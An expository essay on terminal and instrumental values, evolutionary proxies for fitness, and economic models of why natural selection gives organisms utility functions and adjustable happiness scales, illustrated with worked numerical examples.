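# Terminal values, proxies for fitness, and the inference of utility functions from behaviour

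## The question and the terms it needs

A parent with too little food for two people will often feed the child first and eat whatever remains. People have long disagreed about what such a parent values. The parent may value the child's welfare, or may value a state of their own mind, such as relief at seeing the child eat, and feed the child to reach it. Thomas Hobbes took a view similar to the second in 1651 when he wrote that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". A third possibility comes from evolutionary biology. Natural selection favoured organisms that left descendants, so perhaps the parent's concern for the child is ultimately a concern with spreading genes. Similar questions arise about hunger, friendship, enjoyment and the wish to repay a favour. People act from these motives with no thought of reproduction, yet each plausibly helped their ancestors to reproduce.

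### Ends, means and utility

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something an agent wants because it expects the thing to bring about something else it wants. When a parent walks to the market for rice and lights a fire to cook it for their child, the walk and the fire have instrumental value. If the parent wants the child's welfare for its own sake, that welfare is a terminal value. If the parent wants it only for the relief it brings, the welfare is instrumental and the relief is terminal. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe how such chains grow. A desire and a belief together cause a further desire, as when someone who wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is on Main Street comes to want to go there. They argue that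 some desires must start the process, because otherwise the chain would run in a circle or go back for ever.

Ordinary English blurs the distinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, observed that a person can "want" to save a sister's life and "want" to give her penicillin, with the same verb for the end and for the means. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed to treat the two as different data types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts one into the other. His model agent has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome for each action. The expected utility of an action is then

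EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

and the agent picks the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives her the drug. Penicillin itself has no utility anywhere in the calculation. Its whole appeal comes from the probabilities, so an agent who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, with the utility function unchanged.

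A *utility function* ranks outcomes numerically so that the agent's choices maximise its expected value, or so that an observer can describe them as doing so. The hungry parent's utility function might give 10 to the outcome in which the child eats and the parent goes short, and 4 to the reverse. A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns values and beliefs into a choice, such as maximising expected utility. A parent who follows a different rule, always doing what custom demands, might serve a guest before the child while still ranking the outcomes the same way. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the long-run value of a course of action is the sum of those numbers, usually with later steps counting for less. The parent's reward function might subtract a little for every minute of hunger and add something for every spoonful the child swallows.

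Yudkowsky applies the typed scheme to the claim that parents care only about their own feelings. He imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son for the happiness of believing he is well. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still acted on the importance she attached to that decision. Yudkowsky calls this answer a type error. The philosopher's original claim was about utilities: that the mother ranks outcomes solely by her own state of mind. The answer is about the expected utility of an action. In this model, every chosen action has the highest expected utility, so the answer is true of any agent, whatever the agent cares about. Yudkowsky adds that although the mother must imagine her son alive in order to choose, she is trying to bring about his survival, not her thought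 of it. This argument rebuts the philosopher's defence of egoism but not egoism itself, because an egoist could still claim that the mother preferred death to a lifetime of grief, which is a claim about outcomes.

A terminal value can also be outweighed by other values. Yudkowsky first defined terminal values as desirable whatever their further consequences, but he immediately saw a problem with this. He would withhold penicillin from his sister if her recovery led to a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In the model, her recovery and the black hole form one outcome with one utility. Likewise, a parent who lets a child wait for supper while pulling a neighbour from a fire has not shown that the child's welfare was only a means.

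The model separates terminal from instrumental values more cleanly than people do. Yudkowsky doubts that the human brain keeps them apart, since "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel much the same to someone who believes both. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, goes further and says it is unknown whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

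### Why a motive evolved and how it works

*Fitness* means expected reproductive success. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adopts the biologist Alan Grafen's wording: "the number of offspring that a given design of animal will on average produce". Fitness in this sense belongs to a design, such as the disposition to feed one's child first, so one parent's number of children does not measure it. A parent with this disposition may lose every child in a flood, but the disposition still has high fitness if such parents raise more children on average than parents without it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, also count a design's effects on the reproduction of relatives.

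Fitness helps to explain why the disposition exists. How it works inside the parent is a separate question. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, call an explanation *ultimate* if it concerns why a behaviour exists and *proximate* if it concerns how the behaviour works. The ultimate explanation of the parent's act is that ancestors who fed their young first left more descendants. The proximate explanation consists of the child's crying, the distress it causes in the parent and the desire that follows. Scott-Phillips and his co-authors regard the two as complementary and worry that researchers on human behaviour have conflated them. Critics of the distinction include Calcott (2013), who discusses the evolution of cooperation in *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading*.

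Philosophers, including Doris and his co-authors, use "ultimate desire" for what this report calls a terminal value. The term can mislead, because such a desire is part of how the organism works and so belongs to the proximate explanation.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out, as Doris and colleagues recount, that natural selection might well give parents a terminal desire for their offspring's welfare. The slogan "selfish genes" tends to hide this possibility. A parent with this desire would be an altruist in the psychological sense. The same parent would usually not be an altruist in the biological sense, which requires lowering one's own fitness to raise another's, because feeding one's child normally raises one's own fitness. Parental behaviour does not reveal whether a parent has this desire. The general entry on altruism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives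 the example of a mother bear that risks her life to protect her cubs, which people may call altruism in a broad sense without implying that she acts for the cubs' sake.

### Three readings of "proxy for fitness"

A *proxy for fitness* is a cue or goal that correlated with fitness where the organism's ancestors lived. Parental love, hunger and the taste for sugar all plausibly qualify. But someone who calls a motive a proxy may be making any of three claims, and people often switch between them mid-argument.

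The historical reading is that the motive exists because it raised ancestors' fitness. Symons points out that such a claim implies that ancestors had heritable differences in the trait, and that those who had it reproduced more than the others *because* they had it. Since the claim is about the past, it can be true whatever the parent now wants.

On the informational reading, the motive, or the cue that triggers it, carries information about fitness. Symons gives the example of men's sexual attraction to young women. He argues that selection could not have produced a detector of age itself, only detectors of visible features that reliably went with age in ancestral environments. Similarly, a parent's brain cannot detect a child's genes directly, so it responds to cues such as a cry, a smell, or a face seen every day since birth. How well such cues indicate fitness can depend on the environment,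 and an adopted baby can supply the same cues as a biological one.

On the motivational reading, the agent pursues the thing as a means to fitness. The parent would, consciously or not, have the goal of leaving descendants and believe that feeding this child serves it. If so, a parent who learns that the child is sterile should have a weaker wish to feed the child, just as someone who comes to think penicillin harmful no longer wants to give it.

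Only the motivational reading makes care for the child an instrumental value, because a value is instrumental only if the agent expects one thing to lead to another thing the agent wants. The historical reading locates the connection with fitness in the lives of ancestors, and the informational reading locates it in a statistical regularity of the environment. Neither requires the parent to have any belief or desire about fitness, or even to have heard of genes. Both are also compatible with a parent who feeds the child only to stop feeling distressed, so they do not establish that the child's welfare is a terminal value. Whether a motive with this kind of history can be terminal at all is also disputed.

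### Organisms as adaptation-executers

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, reject the motivational reading as a general account of behaviour. They attribute its appeal to a confusion between natural selection and goal-seeking mechanisms in the brain. Selection is a feedback process, so it looks a little like the pursuit of a goal. Some brain mechanisms do pursue goals, adjusting behaviour until the world matches a state they represent internally. The confusion leads people to conclude that because selection tends to increase fitness, organisms must be striving for it.

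Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against biologists who explained behaviour by its present effects. Austin Hughes considered appeals to past advantages a weak method. Robin Dunbar suggested that the varied social strategies within a species might all express one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides replied that an organism has its genes from conception, before it meets the conditions of its life, so present conditions cannot explain its inherited design. In their view, when behaviour does serve fitness today, it is because today's conditions resemble ancestral ones in the respects that matter. They therefore called organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An *adaptation-executer* carries out evolved dispositions without aiming at fitness.

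Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as an example. Among ancestral foragers, children who grew up in close contact were often siblings, so a mechanism that dampened later sexual interest between them reduced inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from a very early age, and the children grew up without sexual interest in one another. A researcher who assumes that people maximise fitness has to look for a hidden reproductive benefit in passing over eligible partners. Tooby and Cosmides see no need to look for one, because close contact in childhood triggered the mechanism just as it did among ancestral foragers.

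Symons gives a starker case from Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth was correlated with obtaining wives.

A chess program only executes instructions, but it makes sense to describe it as maximising its chances of winning. It estimates how good each position is and selects the move with the best estimate. Nothing suggests that the Efe smoker's brain computes an expected number of descendants for each trip to the village, so the comparison does not support the objection that organisms also maximise fitness by executing adaptations, as well as their limited information allows. Tooby and Cosmides accept fitness-maximising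 as a heuristic for building models, provided that nobody mistakes it for a description of the mechanism.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from the slogan and applies it to the notion of purpose. The taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago but now leads them to ice cream. Nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes, he writes, would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compares the taste bud to a Phillips-head screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool. The taste bud itself is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry that makes the organism want more food like what it has just eaten, without representing fitness.

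In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* (2009), Yudkowsky extended the argument to parents. He discusses *Human Grief* (1989), in which Crawford, Salter and Jang asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of two children of different ages and judge which a parent would grieve over more. They compared the grief scores with reproductive value, roughly the number of offspring a person of a given age can still expect to have. Yudkowsky reports a correlation of 0.92 with the reproductive values of the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, and 0.64 with those of British Columbians. He reasons that if grief were a calculation about descendants, even an unconscious one, it would follow Canadian demography. He concludes that parents care about children for the children's own sake, and that genes explain only why such parents exist.

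The data support less than this. The correlation is based on only ten ages, from one day to fifty years, no matter how many people answered the questions. Any two smooth curves that rise in childhood and fall in adulthood will also correlate highly. Even a flawless result would be evidence only against a calculation of fitness based on present conditions. It would leave open whether the parent's terminal value is the child's welfare or the parent's own peace of mind.

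An observer inferring the parent's utility function from the parent's choices has to consider all of these candidates, because care for the child, a wish for relief and a desire for descendants would all ordinarily lead the parent to feed the child first. They would lead to different acts if, for example, the child proved to be sterile or a drug could remove the distress, and an observer who had settled on the wrong candidate would then predict the wrong act.

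## Why selection gives organisms goals other than offspring

Tooby and Cosmides argued that organisms pursue food, company and their children's welfare without aiming at fitness. This does not explain why selection did not instead produce an animal that wants descendants and treats everything else as a means to them. Such an animal would seem to have an advantage, since it would eat ice cream only when it was short of calories and would not walk nine hours for half a day's tobacco. Economists have built models to explain why selection might favour other goals, and these models are also relevant to what an observer can learn from an animal's choices.

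### Too few births to learn from

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) showed that an individual facing a bandit problem, a repeated choice between gambles whose odds it does not know, can adapt quickly to any odds if its utility function comes from the rate at which it produces expected offspring. The individual needs no beliefs about probabilities, only a rule of thumb, which Vromen describes in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. It alternates between two options and tracks how much more total utility one has given than the other. Once the difference passes a preset threshold, it sticks with the option that has given more.

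An animal can assign utilities to outcomes such as meals. Suppose that going hungry, eating a small meal and eating a large meal lead on average to 0, 1 and 1.5 offspring. An animal with those numbers as its utilities will choose whichever of two gambles leads to more offspring on average, once it has learned the odds. An animal that gives the large meal a utility of 2 will pass up a guaranteed small meal for a 60 per cent chance of a large one, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, and it will average 0.9 offspring instead of 1.

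Robson also proved the converse, that any rule that is optimal for every set of odds must have this same utility function implicit in it as a *revealed preference*, meaning one that an observer infers from an agent's choices. The result limits how a perfectly adapted animal can choose, but the animal need not have any such numbers in its head or want offspring.

Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that utilities attach to meals rather than directly to births because births are too rare to learn from. In a steady population, each couple has two offspring on average. In their example, option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse probabilities. An individual that tries each option once, keeps whichever gave more and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B one time in three. Its later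 choices average about 1.56 offspring. An individual born preferring A averages about 1.67, so its type grows faster. The inborn preference reflects the results of many ancestors' lives, which is far more evidence than one individual could collect.

This explains why an animal that learns by trial and error should not wait for births to learn which actions work. A person could do better by reasoning that food keeps people alive and that living people have children, and could want food for that reason alone.

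### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people, if they are rational, do not value only offspring and treat food as a means. People plainly have other goals, since fertility fell as incomes rose during the demographic transition. Rayo and Robson answer that a good choice requires information that no individual has in full. Over many generations, fatty food was a vital source of energy and sunlight helped the body make vitamin D, but no hunter is born knowing either fact. A hunter can, however, see where the prey is today and how strong it looks, which no inherited response could allow for in advance.

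In the model, an agent takes an action x without knowing the state of the environment, σ. The action and the state determine the agent's fitness, y = φ(x, σ). A signal s stands for features of the environment that stayed constant over evolutionary time, and a signal t stands for what the agent observes locally. A player called Nature sees s and gives the agent the utility function U that will maximise expected fitness. The agent then sees t and picks the x with the highest expected utility. Rayo and Robson do not model the process for which "Nature" is a metaphor, a long period of trial and error in which individuals with better utility functions come to dominate the population.

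The ideal action, x*(s, t), maximises expected fitness given both signals. If the agent knew s as well as t, the utility function U = y would lead it to choose that action. If utility could vary with every detail of t, Nature could give utility 1 to the ideal action in each situation and 0 to all others, which would make the agent an automaton. Rayo and Robson think neither arrangement fits people. Nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their offspring's fitness, though people seem to find that compatible mates smell good. A cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is hot, but people also draw inferences and adjust their choices in ways that no inherited list of responses could cover. The model therefore assumes that the agent does not know s and that its utility function does not vary with t.

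For this agent, they prove that the following utility function always leads to the ideal action:

U = y + α(x, s)

The theorem assumes that a higher value of either signal makes a higher σ more likely, that a higher σ makes additional action more worthwhile, and that fitness has diminishing returns in x. The term α is a taste for the action itself that depends on the inherited information. For a single action, the slope of α at each level of x is based on the local signal t that would make that level ideal. An agent that had this t, didn't know s and cared only about offspring would usually want to choose a different level, because its expected fitness would still be rising or falling at x. The slope of α at x is the negative of the slope of this agent's expected fitness there, and the two slopes cancel only at the ideal action.

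Rayo and Robson also prove that U = y is generically not optimal, meaning that it is optimal only by coincidence. An agent that wants only offspring and sees only t makes the same choice whatever s is, but the ideal choice rises with s, so the two choices can match for at most one value of s.

### A worked example

Imagine an animal that stores fat for the winter. Let x be the amount it stores and σ the amount the coming winter will require, with fitness y = −(x − σ)², so that storing too much costs as much as storing too little. Ancestral winters required about 10, with a variance of 1, so s = 10. The animal's own reading of the autumn weather is t = 6, but such readings have a variance of 3. The best estimate weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on s is

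λ = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

and the ideal amount is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. For fitness of this form, Rayo and Robson's utility function is U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)², which here becomes

U = y − 3(x − 10)²

The animal has no beliefs about ancestral winters, so it predicts from the weather alone that it will need 6 units of fat. It would store 6 if it wanted only offspring, but it also likes to be near 10. It stops at 9, where a little more fat would reduce its expected fitness at a rate of 6 per unit and improve the taste term at the same rate. By its own estimate it has given up some fitness to satisfy a taste, but 9 is the best choice given both signals.

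| Animal | Amount stored | Average loss of fitness | Loss if σ is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only offspring, uses only t | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignores t and always stores 10 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Has U = y − 3(x − 10)², uses only t | 9 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Wants only offspring, uses both s and t | 9 | 0.75 | 9 |

The losses are averages over many winters like those the ancestors faced. Most of the improvement comes from the inherited information, since even an automaton that ignored the weather would lose only 1. Other variances would change this balance. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with an anecdote, which does not test the model, about a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers there worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Rayo and Robson suggest that inherited information about large carnivores is more precise than anything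 a hiker can find out, whereas there are often good local reasons to cross a river.

The last column of the table shows the losses from the same choices if the climate had changed and the winter required only 6. The animal with the taste would lose 9, and the one that wanted only offspring and relied on its reading of the weather would lose nothing. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions and mention contraception in particular. Better information would not solve the problem. The weight of 3 suited ancestors who read the weather poorly, and an animal that knew for certain that it needed 6 would still store 9, because 6 was already its estimate.

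An observer who sees the animal store 9 cannot tell whether it expects to need 6 and has a taste for storing close to 10, or wants only offspring and believes the winter will require 9. Watching it in other years may not help, because the animal with the taste stores 7.5 + 0.25t whatever the weather, and so does an animal that wants only offspring and knows both signals. The observer could tell them apart if both became certain that the winter required 6, because only the animal without the taste would cut its stores to 6.

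Even a correct account of the animal's choices does not settle whether it values offspring. Rayo and Robson remark that the split between y and x in their utility function is not unique, because y itself depends on x. In the example, some algebra turns U into

−4(x − 7.5 − 0.25σ)²

plus terms that do not involve x and so cannot affect the choice. Offspring no longer appear. The formula now describes an animal that wants its fat to match a target, a quarter of the way from 10 to what the winter requires. The theorem thus gives no support to the idea that people want offspring and have a few other tastes on top. It shows that whatever they want must lead to different choices from those of an equally informed agent that wants only offspring.

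By the same reasoning, selection can produce goals that concern other individuals. Rayo and Robson consider a second animal that shares the first one's environment, has an independent local signal and can see what the first one did. Suppose it sees its neighbour store 9 and reads the weather as 4. The best estimate from all three signals is 8, and the animal will store that amount if its utility function is y − 4(x − 9)², a wish to be like its neighbour. It needs no separate taste for 10, because the neighbour's choice already reflects the ancestral winters. As the inherited information becomes more precise, the best response follows the neighbour more closely. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes from another monkey's fright but were much harder to teach to fear flowers.

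### Tastes that correct mistakes

The agent in this model reasons perfectly from incomplete information. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a related result for an agent that misreads the evidence it has. They argue that mutation and selection can easily produce a slightly stronger liking for carrots in an animal, but can hardly give it an understanding of vitamin A.

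In the model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of success, for instance surviving long enough to reproduce, is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It gets a signal about each probability, but it must convert both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one is much less reliable. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Accepting may also add a bonus, b, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent accepts when b plus its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q.

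Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best bonus makes the agent indifferent exactly when the two options are truly equally good on average. In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. Without a bonus, p averages 1/2 when the options look equal, so accepting is really better by 1/6. With a bonus of 1/3, the agent is indifferent when p looks 1/3 lower than q, and in those cases p averages 1/3, the true value of q.

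The agent still makes mistakes, because a bonus cannot make its noisy information more accurate. In Rayo and Robson's model, by contrast, the right taste leads to the choice that a fully informed agent would make. In both papers, a desire for offspring alone would be enough only if the agent understood its situation as well as anyone could.

On Samuelson and Swinkels's account, the size of the bonus depends on how the agent misjudges an action's contribution to fitness in close decisions, where a small bonus can change the choice, rather than on how large that contribution is. In one of their examples, the agent overestimates an option on average, yet selection favours pushing the agent further towards it because the agent underestimates it in close decisions. Courtship matters a great deal to reproduction, but it needs no utility of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship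 leads to it. An animal may therefore place only instrumental value on something vital to fitness, and terminal value on something less important that its ancestors tended to misjudge.

The errors may also vary with the situation. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine ancestors who could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but could not judge whether it was safe to skip a meal, because famine might follow years of plenty. If steak had a high utility in every situation, hunters would set out on trips they rightly considered too dangerous, but if its utility were always low, they would leave available meat uneaten. Selection could avoid both problems by making it unpleasant to leave a steak uneaten when it is in plain view. Samuelson and Swinkels see the same pattern in people who put the cashews away before dinner. These people most prefer to have the bowl out of sight, but if it is on the table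 they would rather eat the cashews than look at them. An observer who had seen them only with the bowl on the table might wrongly expect them to fetch more from the pantry.

### Whether choice requires a utility function

Vromen doubts that human ancestors had the abilities these explanations assume. The rule of thumb in the bandit problem involves only simple arithmetic, but the individual has to remember a running total, perhaps for a long time and while doing other things. An individual without that memory might follow an easier rule, staying with an option if the last experience was satisfying enough and otherwise switching. It might then switch between a good option and a bad one forever. So the utility function guarantees success only to creatures that are already fairly clever. Vromen also objects that Robson assumes the capacity to experience utility, which he set out to explain.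 In Vromen's view, Robson has instead explained why intelligence is useful to creatures that already have likes and dislikes.

Vromen's other main objection is that Robson compares utility maximisers only with automata, and gives no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with automata. Vromen offers a third possibility, drawn from evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, and from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's research group. The mind may have many specialised modules and quick heuristics that each respond to particular circumstances, for example with a rule like "if A, do X; if B, do Y". Together these can produce flexible behaviour without a general ability to compare options on a single scale. As evidence, Vromen cites experiments in which people struggled with a simple rule of logic but did considerably better when the task was to catch someone cheating on a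 social contract. Specialised mechanisms also save time and computation in situations that recur. Vromen grants that a general problem-solver could have had the advantage if new situations were common enough.

Robson's converse theorem offers a partial reply, because it applies to any rule. A set of modules that chose optimally whatever the odds would have his utility function implicit in it. But Vromen has in mind modules that work well only in familiar situations, and these do not meet that condition. Robson and Robalino have since argued more directly that utility exists in the brain as measurable neural activity that drives choice, and is not merely an observer's description. If they are right, brains compare some options on a common scale, although that scale may not cover every choice a person makes.

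The dispute matters more for inferring utility functions from behaviour than for whether organisms have terminal values. Vromen himself finds it hard to see how selection could produce automatic responses to goods except through likings and dislikings, so a creature made of modules could still want food for its own sake. But it might not trade food for company or safety at a stable rate. A single utility function fitted to its choices in one setting could then predict its choices badly in another.

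### Fitness and utility as different quantities

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, objects to treating fitness and utility as nearly the same. He accepts that they often rank options in the same order, because animals that prefer what is good for them tend to leave more offspring. But fitness always concerns expected offspring, so biologists can compare it before and after an animal changes its surroundings. For example, they can ask whether prairie dogs do better by digging tunnels than by evolving a tolerance for extreme temperatures. In standard economics, a utility function represents one set of preferences, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. So if someone who wants a new car comes to prefer their old one instead, standard theory gives no basis for saying they have more utility than before.

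For example, if the fat-storing animal's taste had a weight of 1 instead of 3, the animal would store 8 units of fat instead of 9, and its average loss in ancestral winters would rise from 0.75 to 1. No similar figure exists for its utility, because doubling every number in either utility function would not change any of its choices.

Schulz concludes that selection and economic choice lead to the same outcome only under three conditions. Fitness and utility must rank the options alike. The case must involve a single utility function, or utilities that are comparable across functions. And because selection works by small improvements, the best option they can reach must also be the best overall. The models in this section can largely meet these conditions. Each compares an agent's options under one utility function, and Samuelson and Swinkels assume circumstances in which small steps lead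 to the best bonus. Rayo and Robson's theorem gives the agent a utility function different from fitness so that it will make the fittest choice, and therefore never equates the two. Schulz's objection has more force against the argument that a change of tastes would make a person better off by their own standards because it would raise their fitness.

Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, argues that the connection between goals and fitness has weakened over time. !Kung women, he writes, plan to have well-fed and well-behaved children rather than to maximise their surviving grandchildren, but success in raising such children goes with higher fitness. He thinks such connections held in small societies because children got most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates. Families with harmful values left fewer descendants to pass them on, and groups with harmful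 customs may have died out. In mass societies, people get more of their values from outside this circle, so selection removes harmful values less effectively.

Individual learning cannot easily replace the filter. Someone with a false belief about where to find water will soon discover the mistake, but someone who values a thing that lowers their fitness sees nothing wrong. Sterelny concludes that people in mass societies are still good at getting what they want, but that what they want no longer reliably serves their fitness. He presents the decline in inherited values as a hypothesis and does not measure it. The philosopher Don Ross, whom he cites, expects selection to remove fitness-reducing values in the long run, but Sterelny sees no mechanism that would do so, except perhaps in extreme cases.

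Sterelny's argument adds a different source of mismatch to Rayo and Robson's account of how tastes arose, but does not refute it, since they already allow for a mismatch with modern conditions. In their basic model, ancestral conditions produce a taste, even when those conditions have gone. If people also learn their tastes from one another, the fat-storing animal's preference for 10 might come from its neighbours and have no connection with any winter its ancestors survived. An observer who identified the preference correctly could not then assume that it had ever been a good guide to fitness.

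## How enjoyment is set and reset

In Rayo and Robson's theorem, an inherited taste stays the same throughout an animal's life, but much of human enjoyment is less stable. People get used to an expensive way of life or to a physical handicap, and a pay rise can disappoint someone whose colleagues got a bigger one. These shifts make more sense if enjoyment is a signal that helps a person rank the options at hand than if it measures how good their circumstances are, in which case the shifts would be errors.

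### The best scale for a limited instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model happiness as a tool for measuring which of several actions is best. An earlier draft by Rayo and Becker (2005) uses the example of a forager looking for fruit. She chooses the action, such as climbing a particular tree, that she expects to bring her the most happiness, without knowing exactly how much fruit she will get. A harvest of y then gives her happiness V(y). The input to V is the harvest rather than offspring, and the harvest stands for any tangible goal that favoured reproduction in ancestral conditions. Rayo and Becker presume that these goals included wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

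The forager's happiness has a maximum and a minimum, perhaps because a brain has a finite number of neurons, and she cannot feel very small differences in expected happiness. Neither limitation would matter alone. If her happiness had no maximum, a steep enough scale would make every difference large enough to feel. If she could feel every difference, any scale that rose with the harvest would rank her options correctly.

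Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that differences under 0.05 go unnoticed. If happiness rises evenly over harvests from 0 to 100 fruits, each fruit adds 0.01, so two harvests feel different only if they are at least 5 fruits apart. If it rises evenly from 40 to 60 fruits instead, each fruit in that range adds 0.05, so 50 and 51 feel different. But then all harvests above 60 feel equally good and all those below 40 equally bad, so this narrower scale is useful only where harvests usually fall between 40 and 60.

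Luck also affects the best shape. Suppose that harvests from the best tree average 50, with normally distributed luck and a standard deviation of 10. The forager compares trees by the happiness she expects from each, and different scales let her notice different shortfalls:

| Scale | Shortfall in a tree's average harvest that she can notice |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 100 | 5 |
| Straight line from 40 to 60 | about 1.5 |
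| Single step from 0 to 1 at 50 | about 1.3 |
| Single step from 0 to 1 at 80 | none |

Rayo and Becker prove that a single step is the best scale when the distribution of luck has a single peak, as it does here. They compare the best action with one just bad enough for the forager to notice. The gap in expected happiness between the two is largest if V is 1 for every harvest that the best action makes more likely, and 0 for the rest. As her sensitivity improves, the ideal position of the step approaches the average harvest from the best action. The step resembles a bonus that a firm pays a worker for meeting a target. Although the forager's feelings are all or nothing, she can still make fine distinctions between trees, because she compares their chances of success, which vary smoothly.

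The model can allow for the fact that real feelings come in degrees. If extremes of happiness strain the body, the best scale is a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope also spreads out if the forager knows something about the day's prospects that her benchmark does not reflect.

Some evidence supports the model's assumptions. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) cites a study of electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, where neurons responded more strongly up to a certain point and then no further, and evidence that neurons in the primate brain encode relative rather than absolute preferences. These findings support a bounded, adjustable scale, but they do not show that selection put the steep part in the ideal place.

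### Habit and comparison

A scale of enjoyment with one steep part has to move when prospects change. If harvests rise from about 50 to about 80, a forager whose scale is still steep at 50 will be happy almost every day and will have trouble telling a good tree from a mediocre one. Rayo and Becker therefore place the steep part at a benchmark that follows the best available prediction of the harvest, assuming that she acts as well as she can.

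What goes into this prediction depends on how luck behaves. Where changes in fortune last, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's, so the benchmark is

benchmark today = own harvest yesterday

A forager whose harvest jumps from 50 to 70 and stays around there is happy on the first day. After that, her benchmark has caught up and she is happy about half the time, as she was before. If her fortunes change in a more complicated way, the benchmark becomes a weighted combination of many past harvests and she may take longer to adapt. In each case, her expected happiness is the same in every period, and what she feels depends on unpredictable luck.

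Comparison with others has a similar use. When a dry season reduces everyone's harvest, a forager who looks only at her own basket cannot tell bad weather from a bad choice of tree. If she compares her harvest with the average of her neighbours' harvests, she removes the effect of the weather. Where lasting personal fortune and shared weather both matter, the benchmark becomes

benchmark today = own harvest yesterday + (neighbours' harvest today − neighbours' harvest yesterday)

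Suppose she and her neighbours have all been gathering 50, and the neighbours' harvest rises permanently to 60 while hers stays at 50. On the first day, her benchmark is 50 + 10 = 60, so she is unhappy with 50. On the second day, their harvest does not change again, so her benchmark returns to 50, which means she has become used to their success. Rayo and Becker's formula implies that she should mind a neighbour who has always been richer less than one who has recently overtaken her. This prediction goes beyond the common observation that people care about relative income, and surveys that follow the same people over time could test it.

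Such a benchmark might give the forager a reason to hold back, since a smaller harvest today could make tomorrow's more enjoyable. Rayo and Becker suggest two reasons she might not. She may be unaware that her standards will shift, which fits psychologists' findings that people underestimate how far they adapt. Or her benchmark may depend on what she could have gathered rather than what she did, so holding back would not lower it.

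### Why a choice may promise more than it delivers

Robson and Samuelson develop the first possibility, beginning with a study by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People who contemplated living in California expected to be considerably happier there, but people who lived there were no happier than anyone else. To describe such cases, psychologists distinguish *decision utility*, which determines a choice, from *experienced utility*, the reward a person gets once the choice is made.

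Robson and Samuelson's model has two periods. A person makes a choice in each, such as where to live and then how to spend their time there, and luck affects the results. Fitness is the total of the results from both periods. As in Rayo and Becker's model, utility is bounded, the person can't detect small differences in it, and the best utility function is a single step. The position of the step changes between the periods.

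Suppose the best choices should yield 50 units of fitness in each period, and the first result has no effect on the second. When a person is deciding where to live, utility steps up at a total of 100. The first period then goes unusually well and yields 70. The best scale for the second period steps up at 120, because someone who already has 70 and chooses well should expect another 50. If the second period yields only 45, the total is 115, which the person would have counted as a success when deciding where to live but which now feels like a failure. Conversely, results of 30 and 55 add up to 85, which would have looked like a failure in advance but beats the new benchmark of 80. On average, very attractive prospects turn out to be less enjoyable than they looked, and very unattractive ones less bad.

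A person who foresaw the adjustment would have less incentive to choose well in the first period. Robson and Samuelson describe a case in which the second period, if the person chooses well in it, is expected to add the same amount of fitness whatever happened in the first. Expected experienced utility is then 1/2 for every first choice, so a person who wanted only to maximise it would have no reason to prefer one home to another.

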